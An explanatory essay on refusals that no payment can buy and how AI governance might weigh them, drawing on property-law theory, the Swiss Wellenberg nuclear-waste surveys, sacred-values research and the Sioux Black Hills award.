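# Refusals that payment cannot buy and how AI governance should weigh them

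## What a refusal that payment cannot buy is

A categorical refusal is one that a person would not drop at any price. People refuse in this way to sell a family grave, a kidney, a vote or a wedding ring, and a higher offer does not change their minds and may even offend them. Most refusals, by contrast, end when the offer is good enough.

AI has given people new things to refuse. Developers build AI systems from text, images, recordings and medical records that other people made or that describe them. Some of these systems can imitate a particular person's voice or face, and employers use others for work that people used to do. Many who object want payment. Some say that no payment would make the use acceptable, because it concerns who they are or how people ought to be treated. Companies and lawmakers find these objections hard to handle, since the usual way to settle a dispute over a use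 is to agree on a price or have a court set one. The question is whether such a person should have a veto, meaning the power to stop a use by saying no, without having to persuade anyone. Lawyers, economists and philosophers developed most of the vocabulary for this question before AI, while arguing about land and bodily injury.

### Three objections that sound alike

Suppose a town wants to knock down a house to build a road, and the owner objects. She may mean that moving will cost her money, that the town's offer is too low, or that the house is not for sale. The town can meet the first objection by paying her moving costs and the second by raising its offer, but neither step answers the third. Similarly, a voice actor whose recordings a company wants for a speech generator could object that the machine will take their bookings, that the fee is too low, or that they will not have a machine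 speak as them.

People often hold all three objections at once, and shrewd bargainers also say "not for sale", so the words alone do not show which objection someone is making. The legal scholar Lee Anne Fennell gives a useful way to separate them in *Just Enough* (2013). When a government takes land and pays only the market price, she writes, the owner loses any value she placed on the land above that price, the chance to bargain for more than her own valuation, and the autonomy to choose when to sell. The first two are sums of money, however hard they are to determine. Autonomy comes closer to a categorical refusal, but an owner who wants to choose when to sell may be happy to do so next spring. Someone who refuses categorically has no reservation price, the economists' term for the lowest sum an owner would accept.

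We can learn almost nothing about such people from market prices. Fennell imagines two identical houses whose owners value them at $200,000 and $300,000, and two buyers who would each pay up to $250,000. The buyers bid the first house up to just under $250,000, which becomes the market price. If the second owner valued her house at $3 million instead, the price would be the same, because she wouldn't sell in either case. Similarly, the going rate for voice recordings or book licences comes from people who are willing to license, so it is a poor guide to what the unwilling would lose.

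### Why compensation fails

Courts and economists usually understand compensation as the sum that leaves a person no worse off than before. *The Pitfalls of Objectively Measured Just Compensation* (Ackerman, 2025) describes this as the goal of American law when the state takes land, and adds that paying the market price often fails to achieve it.

Economists can write the idea as an equation. Let U stand for how well off a person is by her own lights, and m for the money she has. Compensation is the sum c for which

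U(thing taken, m + c) = U(thing kept, m).

If the owner has a reservation price, some value of c solves the equation, and the only difficulty is finding it. If she refuses categorically, no value does. She may care about the thing so much that no value of c makes the left side large enough. Or she may deny that the thing and money can be measured on one scale. Philosophers call this incommensurability, and on that view the equation itself is a mistake.

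The legal theorist Margaret Jane Radin (1993), in *Compensation and Commensurability*, asked what it means when a court awards $100,000 for a lost arm. On one reading, the arm was worth $100,000, so the victim is indifferent between the money and the arm. On another, the payment is redress. It shows the victim that others take her rights seriously and marks the injurer's fault, without implying that the money is equivalent to the arm. People can therefore owe redress to a categorical refuser. But redress presupposes a wrong, so a developer who plans to use someone's material first and pay later cannot point to the payment as what makes the use acceptable.

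Refusals of this kind also disrupt the calculations behind public decisions. To judge whether a project is worthwhile, officials sometimes ask people what they would pay for a benefit, or accept for a loss, and take the average. The psychologist Jonathan Baron points out that if one person places infinite value on something, that value outweighs everyone else's. If ninety-nine people ask for $100 and one person says that no amount would do, the official must either discard that answer or let it decide the matter. Baron objects to letting it decide because nobody can spend everything on protecting one thing, so people must make trade-offs somewhere.

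Psychologists use the term "protected values" for values that resist trade-offs, above all with money. In 1996 Lim and Baron gave students in Malaysia, Singapore and the United States a questionnaire on twenty issues involving such values. In all three countries the students treated their protected values as absolute, felt obliged to act on them and were angry at violations. Neither posturing nor mere strength of feeling seemed to explain the answers. This is decent evidence that the attitude is common and not peculiar to one culture, but weaker evidence about what people do when the money is real, since the students gave up nothing by their answers.

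Baron and Spranca (1997), in *Protected Values*, proposed that people with such values follow rules about actions rather than weigh consequences. That would explain why the students also objected about as strongly to small violations as to large ones. It may also explain why "we only used a little of your work" rarely satisfies someone who refuses categorically.

### Price, dignity and commodification

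Immanuel Kant's *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) contains the best-known statement of the idea that some things cannot be priced. Kant wrote that everything has "either a price or a dignity". An equivalent can replace anything that has a price, but nothing can replace a thing that has dignity, because it is above all price.

Refusers often borrow this language, but Kant ascribes dignity only to morality and to human beings insofar as they are capable of it, not to houses, valleys or books. On his account, skill and industry in work have a market price, and wit and lively imagination have an affective price, which depends on taste. So a novelist cannot simply say that Kant puts her novels beyond price. She has to show that using her novels in this way amounts to using her, and so breaks his rule that we must always treat humanity as an end and never merely as a means. Stahl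 (2023) reports in *Dignity* that some ethicists doubt the word dignity adds anything to such an argument.

These refusers resist commodification, which means treating something as a good with a price that people can buy, sell and replace with an equivalent. Radin (1987), in *Market-Inalienability*, separates a narrow sense, actual buying and selling, from a broad one, thinking about a thing in market terms even when nobody is selling it. She worries that even discussing bodily integrity as an object with a price changes what it is to lose it. This literature uses the term loosely, and *Moral Limits of What Exactly*, a 2024 paper, starts from that complaint and separates commodification from related ideas such as privatization.

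Radin also describes things that a person may give but not sell, such as human organs in many countries. In the case of AI, a person who says "not for sale" may be willing to allow the use for free, on terms of trust, or may refuse the use whether paid or not. A licence fee addresses neither objection, but respectful terms might win over the person who objects only to selling.

Radin (1982), in *Property and Personhood*, compares a ring stolen from a jeweller with one stolen from a loving wearer. Insurance money makes good the jeweller's loss, because any ring of equal value will do, but perhaps no amount can make good the wearer's. She calls the jeweller's ring fungible, meaning replaceable, and the wearer's ring personal property. She does not conclude that every deep attachment deserves protection. A shoe fetishist may be as attached to a shoe as a spouse is to a ring, and if depth of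 feeling were enough, the claim to protection would be only a strong preference for others to weigh against their own. She therefore looks for a moral consensus about which attachments belong to a healthy life. This is the weakest part of the theory, because a majority may find a small people's sacred site as odd as the shoe, and members of minorities are often the ones who refuse payment.

### Property, liability and inalienability rules

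A legal system has to decide what happens when somebody says no. *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) describes three ways the law can protect what a person holds, and illustrates all three with a house owned by an invented man named Taney.

If a private buyer, Marshall, wants Taney's house, a property rule applies, and Marshall can have it only if Taney agrees to the price. If the government wants the house for a public project, a liability rule applies, and officials can take it without Taney's agreement if they pay a sum set by someone other than Taney. If Taney is drunk, an inalienability rule applies, and he cannot make a valid sale even if he wants to.

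Only the property rule gives Taney a veto, but using that rule everywhere can block sales that would benefit everybody. Calabresi and Melamed illustrate this with a tract they call Guidacres, which 1,000 people own in equal parcels. A nearby town would like a park there, and its 100,000 citizens would pay $100 each, or $10 million in all. The owners value their parcels at $8,000 each, or $8 million in all, so a sale could leave everybody better off. But each owner can guess that the town would pay $2 million more than the parcels are worth to their owners. If enough of them demand more than $10,000, the total exceeds what the town will pay and the sale fails. Someone who withholds consent to a joint project in order to be paid more is a hold-out. A liability rule removes the problem because owners no longer name their own price.

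An owner whose parents are buried on her parcel may be unwilling to sell for any sum. Under the property rule she blocks the park, and under the liability rule she receives the official price, just as a hold-out would. Neither rule depends on her reasons, which officials could not easily check anyway. Calabresi and Melamed concede that if Taney asks $12,000 for his land when neighbouring parcels fetched $10,000, he may be bluffing or he may be sentimentally attached, and nobody can be sure which. So the state pays an "objective" price, knowing that it may be wrong. Complaints about this continue, and The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, lists long-settled homeowners, small businesses and churches among those whose losses the market price leaves out.

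The difficulty of telling a refuser from a hold-out is probably the best argument against vetoes, but its force depends on the project. If the town can lay out the park around the graves, an owner who bluffs gains nothing, and the town can respect her refusal with little loss. A use is separable if it can go on without the refuser's part. A veto over one's own part imposes little on others when the use is separable, but otherwise it lets one person decide for everyone.

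Someone who would refuse at any price does not need an inalienability rule, since a property rule already lets her say no forever. An inalienability rule restricts people who would agree to sell. Lawmakers may want that restriction to protect people from temptation or bad judgment, or because the sale would harm others.

### Whose refusal it is

The graveside owner makes a first-party refusal, one about her own body, data, work, voice or treatment. A third-party refusal is an objection to what other people do with what is theirs. Calabresi and Melamed call the harm behind many such objections a moralism. Their example is Marshall, who is distressed that Taney may sell a kidney. They saw no acceptable way to put a price on Marshall's distress, so the state must either ignore it or forbid the sale. If the state forbids it, Marshall's feelings decide what Taney does with his own body. A third-party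 refusal, however sincere, therefore needs a stronger justification than a first-party one.

Group refusals can resemble both first-party and third-party refusals. A people may refuse to let researchers use its language, sacred places or members' genes. This is a first-party refusal toward an outside company, since the thing belongs to the group or describes all of it, but it works like a third-party refusal toward a member who would like to take part. Somebody also has to speak for the group, and members may dispute who that is.

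### The weight a refusal can carry

A veto is only one way a company or government can respond to a refusal. The table lists the responses roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Form of weight | What it gives the refuser | Is it a veto? |
|---|---|---|
| Hearing | Someone with power over the decision listens first | No |
| Reasoned answer | The decision-maker must explain why the use goes ahead | No |
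| Human alternative | She can deal with a person while the system runs for others | Only over her own treatment |
| Opt-out | The use of her part stops once she objects | Yes, over her own part, if she acts |
| Opt-in | Nobody uses her part until she agrees | Yes, over her own part, from the start |
| Group consent | Nobody uses what the group holds until the group agrees | Yes, but the group holds it |
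| General ban | The use stops for everyone, including the willing | No single person holds it |

The weaker forms matter more than they seem to. The philosopher John Tasioulas (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, argues that people rightly care about how others reach a decision as well as what they decide. A cancer patient may not mind whether a machine or a doctor makes the diagnosis, so long as it is accurate. But a defendant sentenced by a robot judge has lost something, even if the sentence is less biased than a human judge's, because the machine is not a fellow citizen who can answer for it. Stahl gives an example of what happens when nobody can step in. In 2017 an automated system dismissed Ibrahim Diallo, a worker in Los Angeles, and his line manager could not at first find out why. Diallo was out of work for three weeks before the manager traced the error to a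 form that a departed colleague had failed to approve.

The choice between opt-out and opt-in decides who bears the burden. Under opt-out, the refuser has to learn of the use, find the right form and object in time. If she never hears of it, her refusal has no effect, however firm it is. Under opt-in, the use requires her consent, so she is protected even if she says nothing.

The order in the table is also not strict. Group consent is stronger than individual opt-in against an outside company, but it can be weaker for a dissenting member, because the group may agree over her objection. When a use is not separable, individual opt-in gives each person a veto over the whole project, which is why Guidacres does not become a park.

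Sincerity cannot settle how much weight a refusal deserves, because outsiders can seldom verify it and because sincere people also object to what their neighbours do. It matters whose thing is being withheld and whether the use can go on without it, but these tests can conflict, most sharply when a whole community refuses something that others badly want.

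## A Swiss village, nuclear waste and the case against pricing some things

In the early 1990s Nagra, the cooperative responsible for disposing of Switzerland's nuclear waste, proposed burying some of it at Wellenberg, next to the village of Wolfenschiessen in the canton of Nidwalden. In disputes like this, most people tend to agree that the country needs the facility, but no community wants it nearby. Economists' standard remedy is compensation. If the project does more good than harm overall, the people who gain can pay the neighbours enough to make them better off too.

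In spring 1993 the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee surveyed people in the area to test the effect of compensation, and in 1997 they published the results in *The Cost of Price Incentives*. Frey and Jegen (2000) give the figures in *Motivation Crowding Theory*. When asked whether they would permit a repository on their community's land, 50.8% of respondents said yes, 44.9% said no and 4.3% did not care where it went. The researchers then asked again, adding that the Swiss parliament had decided to compensate every resident of the host community. They put the payment at 2,500 francs a year per resident for 117 respondents, 5,000 for 102 and 7,500 for 86. Acceptance fell to 24.6%, and the size of the payment made no significant difference.

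These were large sums. The median household in the survey earned 5,250 francs a month, so at the top rate a family of four would have received nearly half a year's income every year. When people turned down the first offer, the researchers raised it, to as much as $8,700 a year for the group with the highest starting sum. Frey and Oberholzer-Gee report that only one person then switched to yes. In a second survey, of 206 residents, they found a smaller drop in support, from 41.0% to 27.4%, according to Solving for Pattern's blog post *Crowding-out* (2013).

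The quarter of respondents who changed their answer objected to taking the waste for money. They had no categorical objection to the repository, since they had agreed to take it for nothing. Radin describes this attitude in her discussion of things that people may give but not sell. Any categorical refusers would be among the 45% who said no at the start, but the survey cannot show how many there were, because respondents gave up nothing by turning down a hypothetical payment. And since the same people answered both questions, some may have refused the money to show the interviewer that they could not be bought.

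### Why an offer can lower consent

Frey calls his explanation motivation crowding. Some residents agreed out of a sense of civic duty, and the payment weakened that sense of duty by more than the money made up for. Frey and Jegen express this in a short model. Let P be how much a person does of what others ask of her, and E the outside reward or pressure. Her benefits are B(P, E), including the satisfaction of doing her duty, and her costs are C(P, E). She does more until the benefit of doing a little more equals its cost. Writing B_PE for the effect of the reward on that extra benefit, and C_PE for its effect on that extra cost, her response to a larger reward is

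dP/dE = (B_PE − C_PE) / (C_PP − B_PP).

The denominator is positive because extra effort brings diminishing benefits (B_PP is negative) and rising costs (C_PP is positive), so the sign of the numerator determines whether a reward raises or lowers P. A reward normally makes C_PE negative, which raises P, and standard economics assumes that B_PE is zero. But if the reward also reduces the satisfaction of acting from duty, B_PE is negative, and when that effect is larger, a higher reward lowers P.

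Frey and Jegen suggest two reasons why a reward might weaken people's motives. People may feel that the payer is controlling them and stop treating the decision as their own, or they may feel that the payer has failed to recognise their goodwill. A reward that people experience as support can strengthen their motives instead.

The damage may also outlast the payment. Gneezy and Rustichini, whose work Frey and Jegen describe, studied Israeli day cares where parents sometimes collected their children late. When day cares introduced a fine, more parents came late, apparently because they felt they were now paying for the extra time. Lateness stayed at the higher level after the fine ended.

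Crowding-out does not by itself produce a categorical refusal. On Frey and Jegen's account, once the sense of duty has gone, only the ordinary effect of price remains, so a large enough sum will raise consent again. Gneezy and Rustichini found that pattern in experiments on paid tasks, where only the groups that received considerable pay did as well as the groups that worked for nothing. A payment that crowds out someone's motivation may therefore give her a price where she had none before. Consent among the Swiss respondents did not recover, but the offers may have been too small.

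Another explanation is that the generous offer made the site seem dangerous. Bolle, an economist at the Viadrina university in Germany, contrasts crowding-out with a model by Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole in which the person making an offer knows more than the person receiving it. Residents might reasonably think that nobody would pay them 7,500 francs a year to live next to something harmless. If that is why consent fell, good independent evidence about safety would restore it, but such evidence would not sway someone who feels bribed.

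Frey and Oberholzer-Gee anticipated this and asked respondents whether they saw a link between the size of the payment and the level of risk. Only about 6% did. That counts against the signalling account but does not rule it out, since people are not always aware of what swayed them. *Does Financial Compensation Increase the Acceptance of Power Lines*, by Simora, Frondel and Vance, reports a later German experiment in which payments to individuals lowered acceptance of new power lines, while payments to the community had no effect. The paper considers both crowding-out and a signal of harm as possible reasons. A payment to the community would presumably signal danger too, so the difference fits the bribe explanation slightly better, although a personal payment could also suggest a personal risk.

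Money does not always lower consent. *Nuclear waste in my backyard* (Bonev, Emmenegger and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomised choice experiment in which economic incentives reduced opposition from people who accept the benefits of nuclear power but not its burdens. *Incentives and the Siting of Radioactive Waste Facilities* describes a 1980 survey of rural Wisconsin residents, which also gave limited evidence that incentives could raise support for a waste site. The Swiss result is best read as showing that offers can backfire, and planners cannot assume that theirs will or won't.

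### How the village and the canton voted

Wolfenschiessen later held actual votes on the project. *Swiss underground LLW/ILW repository Wellenberg*, a paper on the state of the project, reports that 63% of voters agreed in June 1994 to host the company that would build and run the repository, and that 70% approved the necessary zoning change in December. Both figures are well above the 51% who had said yes in the survey when no payment was offered. The village also backed a test gallery in 2002, when it would have gained financially, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

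So the villagers said yes in a real vote even though they stood to gain financially. This shows that it is risky to predict consent from answers to a hypothetical offer. It does not refute the survey, because a benefit to the whole community differs from a cheque to each resident, and public debate may have changed minds since the survey.

The village's agreement was not enough, because in 1990 the canton had adopted an initiative that gave its voters a say on such projects. *Swiss underground L/ILW repository at Wellenberg*, a paper on the aftermath, reports that 52.5% of the canton's voters rejected the mining concession on 25 June 1995. In 2002, when the plan was only for the test gallery, 57.5% voted against it. People in the rest of the canton were refusing on behalf of a village that had accepted. They could say that the mountain, its water and its risks were partly theirs, which makes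 this more than a third-party refusal, but their claim was weaker than the villagers' own.

The nuclear industry objected that a canton with 28,000 eligible voters could decide what happened to the whole country's waste. Swissinfo reported that the Senate had voted to abolish the cantons' veto and that the House of Representatives wanted to keep it. Parliament removed it in the Nuclear Energy Act of 2003. The quarrel is a real version of Guidacres, except that the country could not go without a site, because the waste already existed.

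### Taboo trade-offs

In Wolfenschiessen the offer seems to have offended some people who did not object to the project. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has studied why some offers offend, and the anthropologist Alan Fiske proposed in *Taboo Trade-offs* that people apply different rules to different relationships. Families share according to need, armies follow rank, voters count equally, and markets go by price. A trade-off becomes taboo when somebody applies market rules to a relationship that has other rules, for example by asking what a friend's loyalty is worth in cash.

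Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) tested such reactions in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*. Their first experiment recruited 127 students from political groups on campus and identified 90 of them as consistent libertarians, conservatives, liberals or Marxist socialists. The students rated five ordinary purchases, such as food and the services of a house cleaner, and nine purchases that American law forbade or restricted, such as votes, body organs and the right to adopt a child. On a seven-point index of moral outrage, the ordinary purchases averaged 2.68 and the others 4.48. The libertarians were the exception, as purchases of votes or organs hardly annoyed them, while the socialists disliked even some of the ordinary purchases.

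The researchers also asked the students whether they would help campaign against a plan to legalise the sale of adoption rights. Both liberals and conservatives were more willing if they had just read about the forbidden purchases, averaging about 5.6 on a seven-point scale, compared with about 4.4 otherwise. Tetlock and colleagues call this moral cleansing, in which people who have merely thought about a tainted trade want to reaffirm their values.

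In a second experiment, 228 people judged a hospital director named Robert. In one version, he had to choose which of two boys who needed a liver would get the only one available. In another, he had to choose between spending $1 million on a liver for a five-year-old called Johnny and spending it on equipment and salaries. People preferred a Robert who saved Johnny, but they also cared how long he had thought about it. Outrage averaged 1.51 when he saved Johnny at once and 3.43 when he did so after long thought. When the choice was between two boys, long thought made people think better of him.

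People who regard something as beyond price may therefore think it wrong for officials or companies even to cost it, whatever the final decision. To an economist, careful costing looks responsible. But a company that starts by asking "how much would you want?" may offend people before it makes an offer.

Tetlock and colleagues point out that people can declare a value infinitely important without acting on it, and their own participants made no real decisions. In other laboratory studies, people gave up supposedly sacred values fairly easily, and some researchers concluded that these values were only "pseudosacred".

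### Material offers in a real conflict

The psychologist Jeremy Ginges, the anthropologist Scott Atran and their co-workers therefore surveyed people whose sacred values were at stake. *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (2007) reports their results for 601 Jewish Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. All three groups opposed the compromises in question. Some respondents also said that their people should never accept the compromise, however great the benefit. Ginges and colleagues call these respondents moral absolutists, and they fit the definition of a categorical refuser almost exactly. They made up 46% of the settlers, 54% of the students and around 80% of the refugees.

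The researchers randomly assigned each person to read one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal. The first contained only the painful compromise. Settlers, for instance, read that Israel would give up 99% of the West Bank. The second added a material benefit, such as a billion dollars a year from the United States for a hundred years. In the third, the other side gave up something sacred of its own. In the settlers' version, the Palestinians would drop their claim to a right of return.

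As an economist would expect, the added benefit reduced anger and support for violent opposition among those who opposed the compromise without being absolutists, but it increased both among absolutists. The pattern held in every experiment with students and settlers, and absolutist refugees responded in the same way. In one settler experiment the added benefit was a life in peace and prosperity instead of money, and absolutists still reacted worse to the deal that included it.

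Symbolic concessions had the opposite effect. When Israel gave up something it held sacred, the odds that an absolutist Palestinian student would report intense anger and disgust roughly halved. Among absolutist settlers, a Palestinian concession cut intense support for a violent response to about a quarter. Respondents did not think these concessions made the deal more likely to succeed, so they were probably not reacting only to a better chance of peace. Ginges and colleagues also quote the Hamas spokesman Ghazi Hamad, who said in a 2006 interview that if Israel apologised for 1948, the two sides could talk about negotiating over the right of return.

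This is stronger evidence than the student studies, because the participants would have lived with the consequences of such deals. But the offer of a billion dollars a year was hypothetical, and the researchers' statistical tests looked for an effect only in the direction they had predicted. Atran and Axelrod, in *Reframing Sacred Values*, extended the work by interviewing leaders on both sides and comparing them with the people they led. It is uncertain whether the findings apply to disputes where nobody is fighting.

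If the results do carry over, people who refuse categorically may still be moved by an apology or an equal sacrifice, which can show respect in a way that a larger sum cannot. But categorical refusals cannot all be treated as vetoes. Settlers and refugees both refused categorically, largely over the same land, so no arrangement could have honoured every refusal, however sincere.

### Five arguments against selling some things

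Psychologists can show that people recoil from some trades, but not whether they are right to. Philosophers have given several reasons why they might be, not all of which support the same conclusion.

Radin's argument starts from the person. In *Contested Commodities* (1996), she extends her earlier point about the wedding ring, arguing that a person's body, close relationships and some kinds of work are part of who that person is. A society that treats them as detachable possessions therefore has a poor understanding of people and makes it harder for them to live well. Radin does not conclude that the state should ban every such sale. She sees a double bind: allowing poor people to sell intimate things may degrade them, but forbidding it may take away their only income. She often prefers what she calls incomplete commodification, in which money changes hands under rules that protect the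 non-market side, as when labour law regulates paid work.

In *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993), Elizabeth Anderson focuses on how a thing ought to be valued. People can use, respect, love or admire things, and these attitudes differ in kind, not degree. Market norms suit things that are properly for use. Anderson objects to commercial surrogacy, for example, because the contract requires a woman to suppress her love for the child she carries and treats her labour as something for others to use. Since this argument concerns what the child and the mother deserve, an outsider can make it as well as the mother can. It therefore applies more widely than Radin's argument and is more intrusive.

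Michael Sandel's *What Money Can't Buy* (2012) makes two objections to selling some things, which people often confuse. The coercion objection is that a farmer who sells a kidney to feed his family may not have agreed freely. The corruption objection is that a market in kidneys may encourage everybody to see people as collections of spare parts. Ending poverty would remove the first objection but not the second. Sandel treats Wolfenschiessen as a case in which an offer of money turned a civic question into a financial one and drove out the residents' sense of duty.

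In *Why Some Things Should Not Be for Sale* (2010), Debra Satz judges markets by the conditions of the trade, and doubts that any class of goods is unsuitable for sale by its nature. She calls a market noxious if the people in it know too little or cannot act for themselves, if some are so desperate that others can dictate terms, or if it does extreme harm to individuals or to society, above all to people's standing as equals. Child labour and debt bondage are clear examples. Better regulation or less poverty can sometimes repair a noxious market. On her view, a poor worker who felt unable to refuse an offer might have a special grievance against the market, while a rich author who refuses to sell a manuscript has none.

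Tetlock's work draws on the idea of constitutive incommensurability from Joseph Raz's *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Two options are incommensurable if neither is better and they are not equally good. One test is to improve one of them slightly. Suppose somebody cannot rank a sum of money against a friendship, and the sum then grows by $1,000. If the two had been equal, the larger sum would now be better than the friendship. If it is not, they were never equal, and the extra money improves that option without bringing it any closer to outranking the friendship.

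Raz adds that refusing the comparison is part of being a friend. His example is a person who would be indignant if offered money to leave a spouse for a month, but who might well take a job that involves a month away. The separation and the income may be identical, but accepting the offer would mean selling the spouse's company, while taking the job would mean accepting the separation as a drawback of work.

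Raz's account partly answers Baron's complaint that nobody can coherently place infinite value on anything. Someone who follows Raz claims that her friendship and money cannot be ranked against each other, not that the friendship is worth more than any sum, so she assigns it no infinite value. She may still have to choose between them, and Raz's account explains why more money need not change her choice. It does not tell an official what to do when her choice would block a road.

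### Whether people may sell what they may give away

Jason Brennan and Peter Jaworski think much of this literature is mistaken. Their principle, which *Revisiting the Moral Limits of Markets* also cites, is "If you may do it for free, you may do it for money." They claim that payment does not make a permissible act wrong. They do not defend a trade in murder, because murder is wrong even when done for free.

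They mainly argue against what they call semiotic objections, which hold that selling something sends the wrong message. In *Markets without Symbolic Limits* (Bleeding Heart Libertarians, 2015), a blog post about their journal article of the same name, Brennan calls these the most common class of objections to markets. The blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2015) gives the example of a spouse who suddenly starts offering the other money, which might suggest indifference or that one partner's time matters more than the other's.

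Brennan and Jaworski reply first that the message depends on convention. They cite anthropologists' reports that among the Merina of Madagascar a husband's gift of money to his wife after sex shows respect, whereas in much of the West it would be an insult. Second, they argue that people can judge conventions by their effects. The Fore of Papua New Guinea used to honour their dead by eating them, which spread a fatal brain disease, and the sensible response was to find another way to honour them. By the same reasoning, if paying for kidneys would save lives and the only objection is that payment seems disrespectful, people should stop regarding it as disrespectful. *Can't Buy Me Love* (Sparks 2017), one of several published replies, notes that critics have made this kind of objection to markets in sex, pornography, kidneys, surrogacy and blood.

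Tetlock's experiment gives the first step some support, since libertarians and socialists on the same campuses disagreed about which trades were offensive. The second step is a good argument about kidneys, because people die as a result of the convention. It is much weaker where the convention does little harm, as with the convention that friends do not invoice each other.

The two steps also don't address some of the arguments. Satz's objections and Sandel's objection about coercion concern what happens to people in a market, not what the market expresses. Brennan and Jaworski can reply that the state should regulate the market instead of closing it, and Satz would often agree.

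Layman (2016), in *Expressive Objections to Markets*, defends the remaining objections. He accepts that symbols vary between cultures and that the benefits of a market can outweigh them. But he argues that many of the objections are about the wrong attitude some transactions embody toward the thing sold, not about symbols. On this reading, Anderson's complaint about surrogacy is that the contract treats the mother and child wrongly, whatever anyone takes it to mean. Layman's reply saves the argument, but its defenders must now show that a given sale embodies the wrong attitude, and attitudes vary from seller to seller. A man who grieves as he sells his late mother's house to pay for his children's schooling doesn't obviously treat it as a mere commodity.

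Another reply comes closer to Raz. Jonker discusses the philosopher Booth's proposal that accepting a market price communicates, in any culture, that the good is open to comparison at that price. Jonker doubts that this saves the semiotic objection, because if accepting the comparison is wrong, communicating that acceptance adds nothing to the wrong. That seems right, but someone can still refuse because she will not make the comparison, and that reason doesn't depend on what her neighbours would think of her if she did.

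Rondel, a philosopher at the University of Nevada, defends the critics more directly, arguing that markets do have some symbolic limits and that critics are not just rationalising their disgust. Even so, Brennan and Jaworski have shifted the burden of proof, so that anyone who wants to stop other people's trades now has to name a wrong that would remain if the conventions changed.

### From "I will not sell" to "nobody may sell"

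Someone who refuses doesn't have that burden, because she isn't trying to stop anyone else's trade. Suppose a company asks two singers to license their voices, and one accepts while the other says her voice is not for sale at any price. Radin can explain how a voice may be bound up with who someone is, and Raz why a higher fee misses the point. Neither explanation implies that the singer who accepted did wrong. He may regard his voice as a craftsman regards a good tool, and he is entitled to. If the singer who refused wanted a law against all such licences, she would need a different kind of argument, probably one like Satz's about desperate sellers or Anderson's about how every voice should be treated.

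Brennan and Jaworski defend a permission to sell. Nobody has a duty to use a permission, so the singer who refuses can agree with everything they write. When many people willingly license their material, that shows at most that licensing is acceptable for them. It doesn't show that those who hold out are being unreasonable, as companies sometimes argue.

Still, an argument against pricing something does not by itself justify a veto, because an urgent public need or some other reason might justify taking it anyway. If Switzerland has to bury its waste somewhere, a government may decide to override a community that refuses. It should then justify the decision by the need and the lack of alternatives, and treat any payment as redress. No such need arises where a use is separable, because the company can record the willing singer and leave the other alone.

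The experiments bear on how to ask for consent. Half of the respondents near Wellenberg would have agreed without payment, and half of those changed their minds when they were offered money. Someone who needs consent could first explain the purpose and ask whether the person is willing at all, and only then raise payment, as something she can decline. People who want payment should still get it, so this is not a way to pay less. An apology or a concession would not work for long as a bargaining tactic either, because absolutists in the Ginges study responded to an adversary who gave up something sacred, and a developer that gives up nothing is only making another offer.

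## The Black Hills award and free, prior and informed consent

When the Swiss parliament abolished the cantons' veto over nuclear waste sites, the voters of Nidwalden lost a power that Swiss law had given them. The Sioux Nation, whose peoples call themselves Lakota, Dakota and Nakota, say instead that the United States broke a treaty when it took the Black Hills of South Dakota from them. In 1980 the US Supreme Court upheld an award of about $105 million for the land, but the tribes have never collected it. They refuse the money because they regard the Hills as sacred and because they had a written promise that nobody would take the land without their consent.

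### The treaty and the taking

The Fort Laramie Treaty of 1868 followed a war in which the Sioux, under Red Cloud, fought to keep settlers off their land. According to the Supreme Court's opinion, published by Justia, the treaty reserved a large territory, including the Black Hills, for the "absolute and undisturbed use and occupation" of the Sioux. A later treaty could give up any of this land only if at least three-quarters of the adult men signed. In Calabresi and Melamed's terms, this was a property rule, except that a whole people held the right and giving it up required the consent of a large majority.

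In 1874 an army expedition under George Custer found gold in the Hills. Soldiers at first kept prospectors out, as the treaty required. In 1875 the government offered the Sioux $400,000 a year to rent the land or $6 million to buy it, but their leaders refused to sell for less than $70 million. That November President Grant secretly decided that the soldiers should stop keeping prospectors out.

War followed. The Sioux defeated Custer at the Little Bighorn in June 1876, but the army soon took the weapons and horses of those who surrendered, which left them dependent on government rations. In August Congress voted to stop paying for rations unless the Sioux gave up the Hills. Commissioners then brought an agreement they had already written. Only 10% of the adult men signed it, but Congress enacted it on 28 February 1877.

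Sioux leaders' naming of a $70 million price complicates the claim that the Hills were never for sale. The figure may have been a real price, or a way to refuse a government that was dangerous to refuse openly, and the leaders could not have sold the land without the three-quarters vote the treaty required. But under the treaty, as under any property rule, the right to refuse did not depend on the reason for refusing. The Sioux position seems to have become a refusal at any price only after the taking, when the money offered was for land the government already held.

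### An award for land the government kept

The Sioux could not sue over the treaty until Congress passed a special act in 1920. The Court of Claims dismissed their case in 1942, describing their complaint about the price as a moral claim that the Constitution did not protect. They tried again before the Indian Claims Commission, which Congress created in 1946 to hear tribes' old grievances, and won in 1974. A year later the Court of Claims held that its 1942 decision barred the constitutional claim, and therefore any interest, though its judges doubted that history held "a more ripe and rank case of dishonorable dealings". Congress lifted the bar in 1978, and in 1980 the Supreme Court upheld the award by eight votes to one.

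The judges had to decide whether Congress had acted in 1877 as the tribes' guardian, exchanging their land for something of equal worth, or had simply taken it. They asked whether Congress had made a good-faith effort to give the Sioux full value. They found that it had not, because nobody had tried to relate the value of the rations to the value of the land. The Act was therefore a taking, for which the Fifth Amendment requires just compensation, and the government owed interest as well as the price of the land.

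The principal was $17,103,484, the value of the land and some rights of way in 1877. Counsel Stack's *Sioux Nation of Indians* (1979) gives the terms of the judgment, which added interest at 5% a year from 28 February 1877 until payment. Simple interest accrues only on the original sum, so every year added the same amount:

17,103,484 × 0.05 = $855,174

Interest over 103 years comes to $88,082,943, which with the principal makes $105,186,427. The court also awarded $450,000, without interest, for gold that trespassers had removed before the Act, bringing the total to $105,636,427. The journalist Tim Giago, an Oglala Lakota, puts the final award at $105,994,430.52 in *Sioux Nation refuses payout for stolen land* (2022), which is higher by about five months' interest.

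With compound interest at the same rate, the award would have been about $2.6 billion. The "objective" price of the Hills depended heavily on an interest convention the Sioux had no part in choosing.

In effect, the courts applied a liability rule a century late, although the Sioux were claiming the property rule in their treaty. The Supreme Court had held in Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock (1903) that Congress may override a tribal treaty with a later law, and the Claims Commission awarded only money. The judgment therefore assumed that the government would keep the Hills, which the Sioux reject, and settled how much it owed.

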